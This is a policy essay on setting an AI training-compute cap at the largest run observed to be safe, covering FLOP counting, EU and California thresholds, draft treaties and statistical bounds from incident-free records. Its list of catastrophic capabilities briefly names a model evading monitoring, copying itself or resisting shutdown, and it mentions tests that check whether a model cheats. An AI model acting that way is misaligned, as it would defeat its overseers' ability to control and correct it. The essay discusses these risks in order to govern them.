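# Setting an AI training-compute cap at the largest runs observed to be safe

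## Training compute and what it means to cap it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Some researchers and campaigners fear that further growth will produce a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people, or that could escape human control. They have proposed an international agreement to forbid training runs above a fixed amount of compute. One candidate for that limit is the compute used in the largest run whose model has so far shown neither ability.

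### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

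For a language model, two design figures are enough for a good estimate. One is the number of parameters, the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

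*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. Running at full speed, 200,000 A100 chips would take a week to do that much computation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 took about 120 times as much.

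Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. Compute estimates for these models should count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, explains for its own estimates. For example, V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who mistakenly used all 1.6 trillion parameters would get 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times too much.

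### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages, and the formula above covers only the first. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and picks up most of its general knowledge. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. DeepSeek-AI, for instance, first made separate specialist versions of V4 for mathematics, coding, agent work and other domains, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

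Researchers disagree about whether a legal limit should count both stages. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and the largest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. Measuring every fine-tuned version would also be a heavy burden, because other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Their advice soon became dated as post-training grew. In a 2025 joint post, writers from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind agreed that pretraining had once made up 90 to 99% of the total. But they estimated that compute for reasoning training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to work through hard problems at length, was growing tenfold every three to five months. Reasoning training also appeared to add more capability per operation than further pretraining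 did.

The same paper points to compute that the usual total leaves out. A developer may train a small model to copy the outputs of a large "teacher", and the small model's total then doesn't count the teacher's compute. Developers also use compute to generate artificial training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 model came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget, and to build the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. No agreed standard for measuring training compute existed when *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared.

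Under a strict cap, the rules for counting compute would decide whether some models comply. V4-Pro's pretraining falls about 3% short of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law. Whether the finished model exceeds that threshold depends entirely on how one counts post-training.

### Why limit compute when the worry is capability

Advocates of a cap care about what a model can do, and they count training operations only as a proxy for that. The proxy appeals to them mostly because a developer can calculate it before a large run starts, when it has to reserve chips and choose the size of the model and the dataset. The EU's AI Act relies on this, and Recital 112 notes that training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute beforehand. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. By then someone could steal or misuse it, or, in the case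 that most worries advocates of a cap, the model could already be acting against its developers. A rule meant to prevent a dangerous model from being created therefore has to limit something that can be measured earlier.

Heim and Koessler add several practical reasons. Firms that rent out chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data, which would matter a great deal between states that do not trust each other. A compute limit is also hard to evade. A developer could adjust a model to score lower on a particular test, but with the same training methods it cannot cut compute without making the model weaker. Finally, a high limit would not affect universities and small firms, because 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 chip rental prices, by a rather optimistic estimate.

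The weakness is that the link from compute to danger runs through several steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, so smoothly that researchers describe the relationship with formulas called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but neither step is smooth. Small early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives a model no credit for getting steadily closer to the right answer until it is exactly right. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues in response that exact success is often what matters. That seems right for dangerous abilities in particular, since an attack on a computer network, for example, either gets in or fails.

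The relationship also shifts as methods improve. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the newer model's pretrained version roughly matches V4-Pro's with a quarter of the active parameters.

### Reporting thresholds and hard caps

So far, laws have used compute thresholds to trigger scrutiny rather than to cap training. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks on it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches. The extra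 duties no longer apply if the provider convinces the Commission that its model does not match the most advanced ones.

SB 53, a California law of September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The European Commission must amend the EU threshold when technical developments require it, and a California state department must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

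Neither law prohibits any training run, whereas a hard cap prohibits all training above a set level of compute. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A reporting rule would allow all of these models, though each would add to the regulator's work, while a hard cap at the same level would prohibit training them.

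Mistakes also do more harm under a hard cap than under a reporting threshold. If a reporting threshold is too low, companies do unnecessary paperwork. If a hard cap is too low, the world goes without useful models, and if it is too high, a dangerous model can pass without further checks unless the treaty adds them. EU law lets a company rebut the presumption that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. This would be hard to do under a cap, because the company couldn't train the model and so would have nothing to test.

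For reasons like these, Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as a first filter, with tests of the actual model deciding which precautions to require. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Supporters of a hard cap can agree and still object that the tests come too late. The disagreement is about how likely a single run is to produce a model that its developer cannot contain. If that is very unlikely, filtering first and testing afterwards is clearly better.

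### Catastrophic capabilities and how evaluators look for them

A catastrophic capability is an ability that could cause or enable mass casualties or loss of human control, whether through misuse or through the model's own conduct. Discussion centres on a few kinds:

- Biological and chemical weapons: the model gives expert-level help to people who could not otherwise make or release them.
- Cyberattack: the model finds and exploits flaws in the software that hospitals, banks or power grids depend on.
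- Automated AI research: the model does the work of AI researchers, so that its successors may arrive faster than anyone can test them.
- Escape from human control: the model evades monitoring, copies itself elsewhere or resists being switched off.

The legal definition in SB 53 is similar but does not mention automated research. It covers a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. It sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

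Developers and outside testers check for such abilities by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask the model questions about laboratory procedures that normally only a specialist could answer, or give it a practice network to break into. To study its tendencies, they might put it in a situation where cheating would help it succeed and watch what it does. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune and otherwise enhance the model before judging it, because the unmodified model may not show everything it can do.

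Even where the law requires an evaluation, there is still no settled view of what counts as sufficient. In *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service notes that the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies for technical standards on general-purpose models. For now, the Commission refers companies to a code of practice.

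### No known danger level

A treaty's drafters cannot use any of these tools to determine the level of compute at which dangerous abilities appear. Scaling laws predict loss, but no accepted method turns a predicted loss into a prediction of specific abilities, such as whether a model will be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind conclude that the current understanding of how compute relates to capability "lacks a robust empirical foundation".

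The compute thresholds now in law do not show where danger begins, because lawmakers set them by reference to the models of the day. According to Heim and Koessler, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered a handful of the most advanced models in mid-2024. No model had then officially reached 10^26 FLOP, the threshold the US government chose in 2023 for a reporting rule that President Trump later revoked. Such thresholds are good enough for a filter, since models above them get a closer look and regulators can change the thresholds later. A hard cap relies on the number alone, and since nobody can calculate where the danger begins, the number needs some other basis.

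## The argument for a cap at the largest safe run

Past experience could supply that basis. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train as of 2025. None of them had killed large numbers of people or escaped human control. An anchored cap uses this kind of record to set the limit at the largest run whose model people have observed to be safe, and the treaty forbids anything larger.

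### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably predict what a training run larger than any before it will produce.
2. Completed runs are the only direct evidence of what a given amount of compute produces.
3. Observers have found the models from every run up to some size, C, to be safe.
4. A ceiling on training should not exceed the evidence of safety.

Therefore, the ceiling should be C.

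Premise 1 follows because scaling laws predict a model's loss but not its specific abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that more capable models will probably have unexpected dangerous abilities that no existing model has shown.

Premise 4 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to train a larger model. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, defends such a rule by pointing to other high-risk industries, where a company has to show that a project is safe before starting it. People also defend it by comparing the two possible mistakes. If Anyone Builds It's *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the website of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, says that a limit that is too low hampers a few people's projects, while one that is too high means that everyone dies. That page is about how many chips a private person may own,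 where an overly strict limit does little harm. A ceiling on the world's most advanced models would sacrifice far more, and MIRI's own treaty drafters accept that it would mean giving up useful AI. The comparison still favours caution, but how much caution depends on how likely one thinks the next run is to be fatal.

The four premises establish only that the ceiling should be no higher than C. A ceiling of one tenth of C would also satisfy them. The argument for a cap at exactly C needs the further premise that the ceiling should be no lower than safety requires, because each reduction deprives the world of useful models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes nearly the same purpose for a threshold, which is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. People who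 accept all four premises can therefore still disagree about whether C leaves enough room for error, and so about where to set the cap.

Finding C is also harder than it sounds. Suppose that developers have completed runs of 1, 3 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and that only the model from the middle run turns out to have a catastrophic capability. This can happen because the models differ in data and methods as well as in size. The largest safe run is then 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but a cap at that level would permit a repeat of the dangerous run. Premise 3 avoids this by requiring that every run up to C be safe, so in this example one bad result lowers the cap to 1 × 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators would also have to know how large each run was, and companies often keep that secret. When MIRI's researchers charted the training compute of notable models, they had confident estimates for only some of them.

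### Three meanings of "observed to be safe"

People can mean at least three different things by premise 3, and the value of C depends on which one they mean.

The weakest meaning of "observed to be safe" is that no catastrophe has happened. Anyone can check this from the news, and every model so far passes, so C is the largest run to date. But a model can pass after only three weeks on the market, or after a year in which nobody with bad intentions tried to use it, and a small number of trials without an accident is weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen.

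A more demanding meaning of "safe" is that testers looked for catastrophic capabilities and found none. This is closer to what advocates of a cap care about, since testing can in principle reveal danger before anyone gets hurt. But test results can be inconclusive. MIRI noted in its discussion of the thresholds that AI companies had recently begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Nobody has shown whether such a model has the capability. If doubtful models count as safe, C stays at the level of the most advanced models; otherwise, it falls to the level of the largest older model that testers could clear with confidence. Premise 4 puts the burden of proof on the developer, so someone who accepts it should not count doubtful models as safe.

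Finally, "safe" can mean that a model has a catastrophic capability but its developer has contained it, for example by filtering requests, restricting who can use the model or monitoring what it does. Containment may justify letting that developer keep operating the model, but it is a poor reason to set a training cap at the model's size. The cap would let every developer in every member state train one like it, including developers with weaker safeguards and those who publish their models for anyone to download. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) advises regulators to assume that if users can remove a widely available model's guardrails, someone will. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), similarly argues that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by being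 run, governments have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained.

Only the second of these findings, the absence of the capability, is really evidence about what C operations produce. The absence of a catastrophe depends partly on how people happened to use the model, and containment depends on the company that runs it. An anchored cap therefore requires either good test results or separate rules on safeguards for every model near the limit.

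### The open letter and the line at GPT-4

The best-known call to stop at an existing model came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter.

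The letter described the newest models as unpredictable and said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. These claims resemble premises 1 and 4. However, the letter did not argue that GPT-4 was safe, and the model had been out for only eight days, too little time to establish that. GPT-4 served as the line because it was the most powerful model publicly known, and because an immediate pause has to take existing systems as its limit. The letter also defined that limit by capability ("more powerful") and gave no amount of compute, although a laboratory can confirm a model's capability only after training.

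The campaign group PauseAI later proposed a similar limit with a numerical threshold. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the threshold combines 10^25 FLOP with a model's number of parameters and with "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4". PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the capability criterion may be hard to enforce. Another proposal in the review, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Bilge's limit would have allowed a run of GPT-4's size but not one much larger. His limit is about as close to an anchored cap as any published proposal comes in its level, though not necessarily in its reasoning.

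Miotti also came close to this reasoning. *Taking control*, published shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti described as around the size of ChatGPT. Miotti also wrote that the most advanced systems of the time were not yet powerful enough to pose an extinction risk. A cap based on that judgment alone would have been at GPT-4's level, more than ten times higher, but Miotti chose the smaller and more familiar system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses the same figure as its "Moratorium Threshold" and sets a second threshold of 10^21 FLOP that triggers regulation.

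### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft sets out the most detailed reasoning about a specific number. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article IV contains three limits:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Models that existed before the treaty may stay in use, but nobody may give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.
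- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, and inspectors monitor them.

The article's notes begin much like the anchored-cap argument. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training, they limit compute and use existing models to judge how much is acceptable. They write that the performance of the best current AI "informs amounts of computing hardware that appear safe", provided that training methods are those of mid-2025. In a separate discussion of the thresholds, MIRI states that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

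On those premises, an anchored cap would have been above 10^26 FLOP, since xAI's Grok-3 had passed that mark in February 2025. MIRI's limit is more than a hundred times lower, and is below the training compute of even some models that were only near the frontier. The draft gives estimates of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and a count of between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 as of mid-2025. A run at the limit would cost about a million dollars.

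MIRI gives several reasons for setting a cap so far below the largest runs observed to be safe, starting with the state of current models. Besides the doubts about weapons, there were anecdotal reports that AI was speeding up research inside AI companies, and OpenAI had said it planned to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If today's models are close to dangerous, a cap at their level leaves almost no safety margin. MIRI compares this to driving through fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, when the right decision is to brake hard.

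Delay is another reason for the gap. MIRI imagines that a treaty would take effect one to two years after it is proposed. By then, better methods would make a new 10^24 FLOP model more capable than the 10^24 FLOP models that had been judged safe. Scher and colleagues therefore describe the gap as breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress. The draft also limits research to slow that progress.

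Even so, MIRI calls its own figure a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins. It also says it is not tied to these particular numbers. The size of the buffer is the weakest part of the case. MIRI explains well why there should be a buffer, but the same reasons would support a cap ten times higher or lower. A cap anchored to the largest safe run at least gives a definite figure once people agree on what counts as safe.

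MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it hopes that the danger begins well above the present frontier. It recommends staying below the frontier only because it cannot tell how far above it the danger begins. By contrast, someone who wants to freeze AI at its present level, for example out of worry about job losses, might want a cap so low that no new model ever beats the existing ones.

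### Caps above and below the record

Other proposals set the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specified a hard cap. The other four dealt with verification and did not specify a number.

One of the four, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use controls on chips to stop large runs. The comparison lists its strict limit as 10^25 FLOP, but the paper gives that figure as an example of the thresholds that regulatory proposals cite for closer scrutiny. The paper argues carefully for using compute as the measure but makes no comparable case for this level. It also rejects tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests miss failures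 that nobody has thought of. Someone who takes that view cannot easily accept premise 3 in its most useful sense.

In the March 2025 edition of the essay, Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre notes that this was more than anyone had yet used to train an AI system, and that a larger or smaller number might prove justified as researchers learn how capability grows with compute. Aguirre also urges a precautionary principle: "Developing systems and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe is a dangerous road." Taken alone, that sentence would support an anchored cap or something stricter, and it is hard to reconcile with a limit above every run then known.

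This is because Aguirre's cap has a narrower purpose, which is to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and would use other rules to deal with those. Developers of AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous would be strictly liable for any harm it does, and they would need approval of their safety plans before training. Aguirre would also limit how fast a model may run to 10^20 FLOP/s. The 10^27 cap therefore backs up several other safeguards, whereas MIRI's draft relies much more on its training limit.

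*A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and three colleagues, sets the remaining limit, also 10^27. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, this is the top of a range starting at 10^25 in which developers need a licence. Miotti's recommended ceiling thus rose a thousandfold between 2023 and 2025, while the largest known run grew much less, from about 2 × 10^25 to a few times 10^26, so growth in training runs does not fully explain the higher ceiling.

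| Proposal | Strict limit (FLOP) | Compared with the largest run at the time | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | More than 10 times below | About the size of ChatGPT |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | More than 10 times below | A figure common in regulatory proposals |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | More than 100 times below | What appears safe, less a buffer |
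| Aguirre, March 2025 | 10^27 | Above | A backstop against superintelligence |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | Above | The top of a licensing range |

The proposals count operations slightly differently, but the differences don't change the order of the table. Miotti's 2023 treaty counts 32-bit operations, and MIRI's draft converts everything to 16-bit operations if that gives a higher total. Aguirre counts every computation that contributed to a model, including the training of any larger model that helped produce its data, so 10^27 is a little stricter than it looks.

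No proposal in the table sets its cap at the largest run observed to be safe. The strict proposals follow most of the argument but set the limit lower, to leave a margin. The permissive ones do not follow it, since a cap of 10^27 in early 2025 allowed runs several times larger than any on record. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) helps to explain why none of them sets the cap at the frontier. It says that models above the frontier may have new abilities that are difficult to predict, and that models at the frontier may already have dangerous ones. It describes a threshold below the frontier as the most cautious choice, but one that may impose unnecessary burdens. Anyone worried enough to want a cap is likely to worry about present models too, and therefore to want a margin.

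### Whether completed runs are the only evidence

The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in premise 2. If researchers can learn something about a run of size 10C without carrying it out, perhaps the cap could be set above C. Scaling laws, trends in test scores and theoretical estimates might provide such evidence.

Scaling laws are the most precise. In a 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that the developer chooses the model's size well:

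loss ∝ compute^−0.05

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4% (2^−0.05 ≈ 0.966), and multiplying the compute by ten lowers it by about 11%. Such forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

MIRI's first objection is that someone still has to connect the loss to abilities that matter. An 11% fall might make a model's prose slightly more fluent, or it might let the model plan a long cyberattack for the first time. Barnett and Besiroglu tried to make this connection in 2023 by considering how much text a judge needs to tell a model's writing from a human's. The amount grows as loss approaches its minimum. If a whole research paper isn't enough, the model can presumably write research papers. This method roughly estimates how much compute is sufficient for a task,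 but a safety limit depends on how much is necessary. That could be much less, since a model might manage the task long before its writing became indistinguishable from a human's.

The other way to make the connection is through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Researchers can plot scores against compute and extend the line. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 too, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how many of a set of programming problems it would solve. MIRI accepts that such correlations exist but objects that the benchmark has to match real-world ability, which is notoriously hard to arrange. A model may score well on questions about virology and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory, or the reverse. Scores can also jump as models get larger. A line through the near-zero arithmetic scores of GPT-3's small early versions would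 have predicted that larger models would also fail.

MIRI's second, broader objection is that a scaling law describes what happens when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else, but algorithms and data are also improving fast. A curve based on last year's methods therefore cannot show what the whole field will be able to do with 10^27 FLOP in two years. MIRI accepts that more compute will bring more capable models in general, but considers this much too vague a basis for a limit.

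Some estimates of how much compute would be dangerous rest on theory rather than on observations of existing models. Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy compared AI training with biology. If a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, then about 30 years of life, or 10^9 seconds, comes to 10^24 FLOP. If the comparison is instead with all the computation that nervous systems performed in the course of evolution, the figure is around 10^41. Models have now been trained with well over 10^24 FLOP without becoming superintelligent, so that amount does not guarantee danger with the methods available, though it might still be dangerous with better ones. One reader who commented on MIRI's post thought that 10^20 FLOP, which a single modern chip can perform in a little over a day, might be enough for superintelligence. These estimates span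 about twenty powers of ten, so they cannot help a negotiator choose between a cap of 10^25 FLOP and one of 10^26.

A good reply to MIRI is that a cap requires only reasonable confidence that a larger model will not be catastrophic, not an exact forecast of what it will be able to do. For small increases in compute, that confidence is easy to get. A run of 1.1C lowers the loss by about half a percent compared with a run of C. If the model at C is far from being able to help with a bioweapon, it would be surprising if the model at 1.1C could. The evidence from completed runs grows weaker as proposed runs get larger, but it still applies just above C.

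The anchored cap also relies on extrapolation, because nobody who trains a model at size C after the treaty will repeat the old run exactly. The data will be newer, the methods will differ, and the post-training may be much longer. Expecting the new model to be as safe as the old one means extrapolating from one training recipe to another at the same size. MIRI's objection about changing methods applies to this step as much as to a step up in size. Its draft addresses this by restricting monitored runs to approved techniques. But freezing techniques and data would also make scaling laws more reliable, and MIRI concedes that solid predictions might then be possible.

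Premise 2 should therefore say that completed runs are the best evidence, not the only evidence. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because extrapolation works well for short steps and badly for long ones, and a treaty that permitted one short step on this ground would soon face a request for another. Trends can also support a lower cap, as when MIRI uses them to argue that current models may be close to dangerous abilities. Because setting the limit too high is much worse than setting it too low, it is reasonable to let uncertain evidence lower the cap more readily than raise it. The revised argument supports a presumption against going far beyond C, but it does not show that C is the uniquely correct limit.

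### Practical advantages

One argument for an anchored cap, which does not depend on what the evidence proves, is that it interferes little with the AI that people already use. Companies could keep training models as large as their current ones, with new data and corrected faults, and newcomers could build competitors. A treaty with a stricter cap can exempt old models, which reduces this advantage. MIRI's draft does so, partly because developers have published many of these models and no government could now stop people from running them. Under MIRI's limits, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones of the same size to replace them. The existing models would slowly go out of date, with only modest further training allowed to update them.

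A second advantage is that negotiators can see what they are agreeing to. A limit tied to an actual model is easier to defend than one chosen by estimate, since ministers can use that model and ask their own experts to test it. Scher and colleagues ask readers to treat their thresholds as guesses, and a government that dislikes 10^24 could propose 10^25 with as much authority. Arms control offers a precedent for basing limits on what already exists, since the SALT I agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet launchers for strategic ballistic missiles at existing numbers. Numerical limits also prevent quarrels about wording, as Scher and colleagues observe of the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

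States can also agree to limits below the forces they already have. The same paper cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to give up thousands of warheads. In both cases, though, the states understood the effects of the weapons very well.

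A higher cap is also easier to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-type chips, as long as nobody is hiding them. At around 1,000 chips, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. At full speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 10^18 FLOP/s, so a hidden site of that size could break a cap of 10^24 in 12 days but would need more than three years to break one of 10^26. Both would take longer in practice, because chips run well below full speed.

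This matters, but it cannot show that the higher limit is safe. If 10^25 FLOP is enough for a catastrophe, even a perfectly enforced cap at 10^26 FLOP would not prevent one.

### Whether the anchor ratifies what the industry has built

Critics can object that an anchored cap lets AI companies set the limit. The companies chose the size of their training runs to suit their budgets and their rivalry, and the treaty would then declare that size acceptable. If they had spent ten times as much before the talks, the cap would be ten times higher, even though no one would understand the risks any better. Miotti makes a related complaint about the companies' voluntary safety policies, which let developers continue until auditors find evidence of danger. In Miotti's view, this presumes that AI is safe until someone proves otherwise, which is the reverse of normal practice in dangerous industries.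 An anchored cap relies on the same presumption if "observed to be safe" means only that nothing terrible has happened yet. Premise 3 would then give the companies the benefit of the doubt that premise 4 was supposed to deny them.

The objection becomes more serious once companies expect a treaty. If they know that negotiators will set the cap at the largest safe run, each company has a reason to complete a larger run before the deadline, and so does each government that wants room for its own firms. The prospect of a cap would then speed up the growth in training runs that it was meant to stop. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by counting only runs completed before the talks became public. They could also require a period of testing and use before a run counted as observed, so that a model rushed out in the final weeks would not raise the cap.

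Defenders can reply that a cap is not wrong just because it is based on runs whose size the companies chose. The companies did not choose what the runs would reveal, and if good tests show that the resulting models lack catastrophic capabilities, that is useful knowledge whatever the motive for training them. A limit well below the frontier can also entrench the industry, in some ways more deeply than a cap at C. Under MIRI's draft, companies that trained large models before the treaty could keep using them, while no competitor could ever train an equal. A cap at C would at least let rivals catch up.

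This reply succeeds only if the test results are reliable. A comment under MIRI's post accused regulators in Europe and California of choosing their thresholds for political convenience instead of basing them on a safety analysis. The same criticism would apply to an anchored cap if nobody had properly tested the models it was based on. That cap would freeze compute at the current level, which may be all that governments can agree on, but they could not honestly claim to have chosen the number based on evidence.

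## What a record without catastrophe can prove

The simplest evidence that governments could cite for an anchored cap is that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. Doctors have similar evidence when a new operation has gone well for its first few dozen patients. Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how dangerous the operation could still be, which also works for AI models if certain assumptions hold.

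### The bound after zero events

Suppose that each of n models has the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe, and that one model's outcome has no bearing on another's. The chance that all n turn out harmless is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would take remarkable luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that much luck would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

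For large n, p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" known to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had answered the slightly different question of how likely the next trial is to go wrong. If every value of p seems equally likely before any trials, that probability after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2).

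| Clean trials (n) | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | Laplace, 1/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable | 33% |
| 2 | 78% | not usable | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 1.0% |

A bound of 9.5% means that 30 clean trials are too few to rule out a rate that high, not that about one model in ten would be catastrophic. Laplace's figure is a best guess rather than a bound, but it depends on what one assumed beforehand. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative starting assumption that puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, gives 1.6% after 30 clean trials, about half of Laplace's figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that different starting assumptions, each meant to express ignorance, can give conflicting advice. It also advises against treating the upper bound as an estimate in later decisions,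 and recommends using whatever else one knows about the problem.

All these figures are high for an event that could kill millions of people. The world would need about 3,000 models without a catastrophe to lower the bound to one in a thousand per model. Only about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

### Few runs near the top

Those 30 models are not all evidence for the same cap. Suppose for now that danger never falls as compute rises. A harmless model is then evidence that training with the same amount of compute or less is safe, so the evidence for a given cap is the number of harmless models trained at or above it.

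Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that only two publicly available models were above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. The bound was therefore 78% for a cap at 10^26 FLOP, compared with 9.5% for a cap at 10^25. For a cap at C, the size of the largest safe run, only that run counts, so the bound is 95%, which is almost uninformative.

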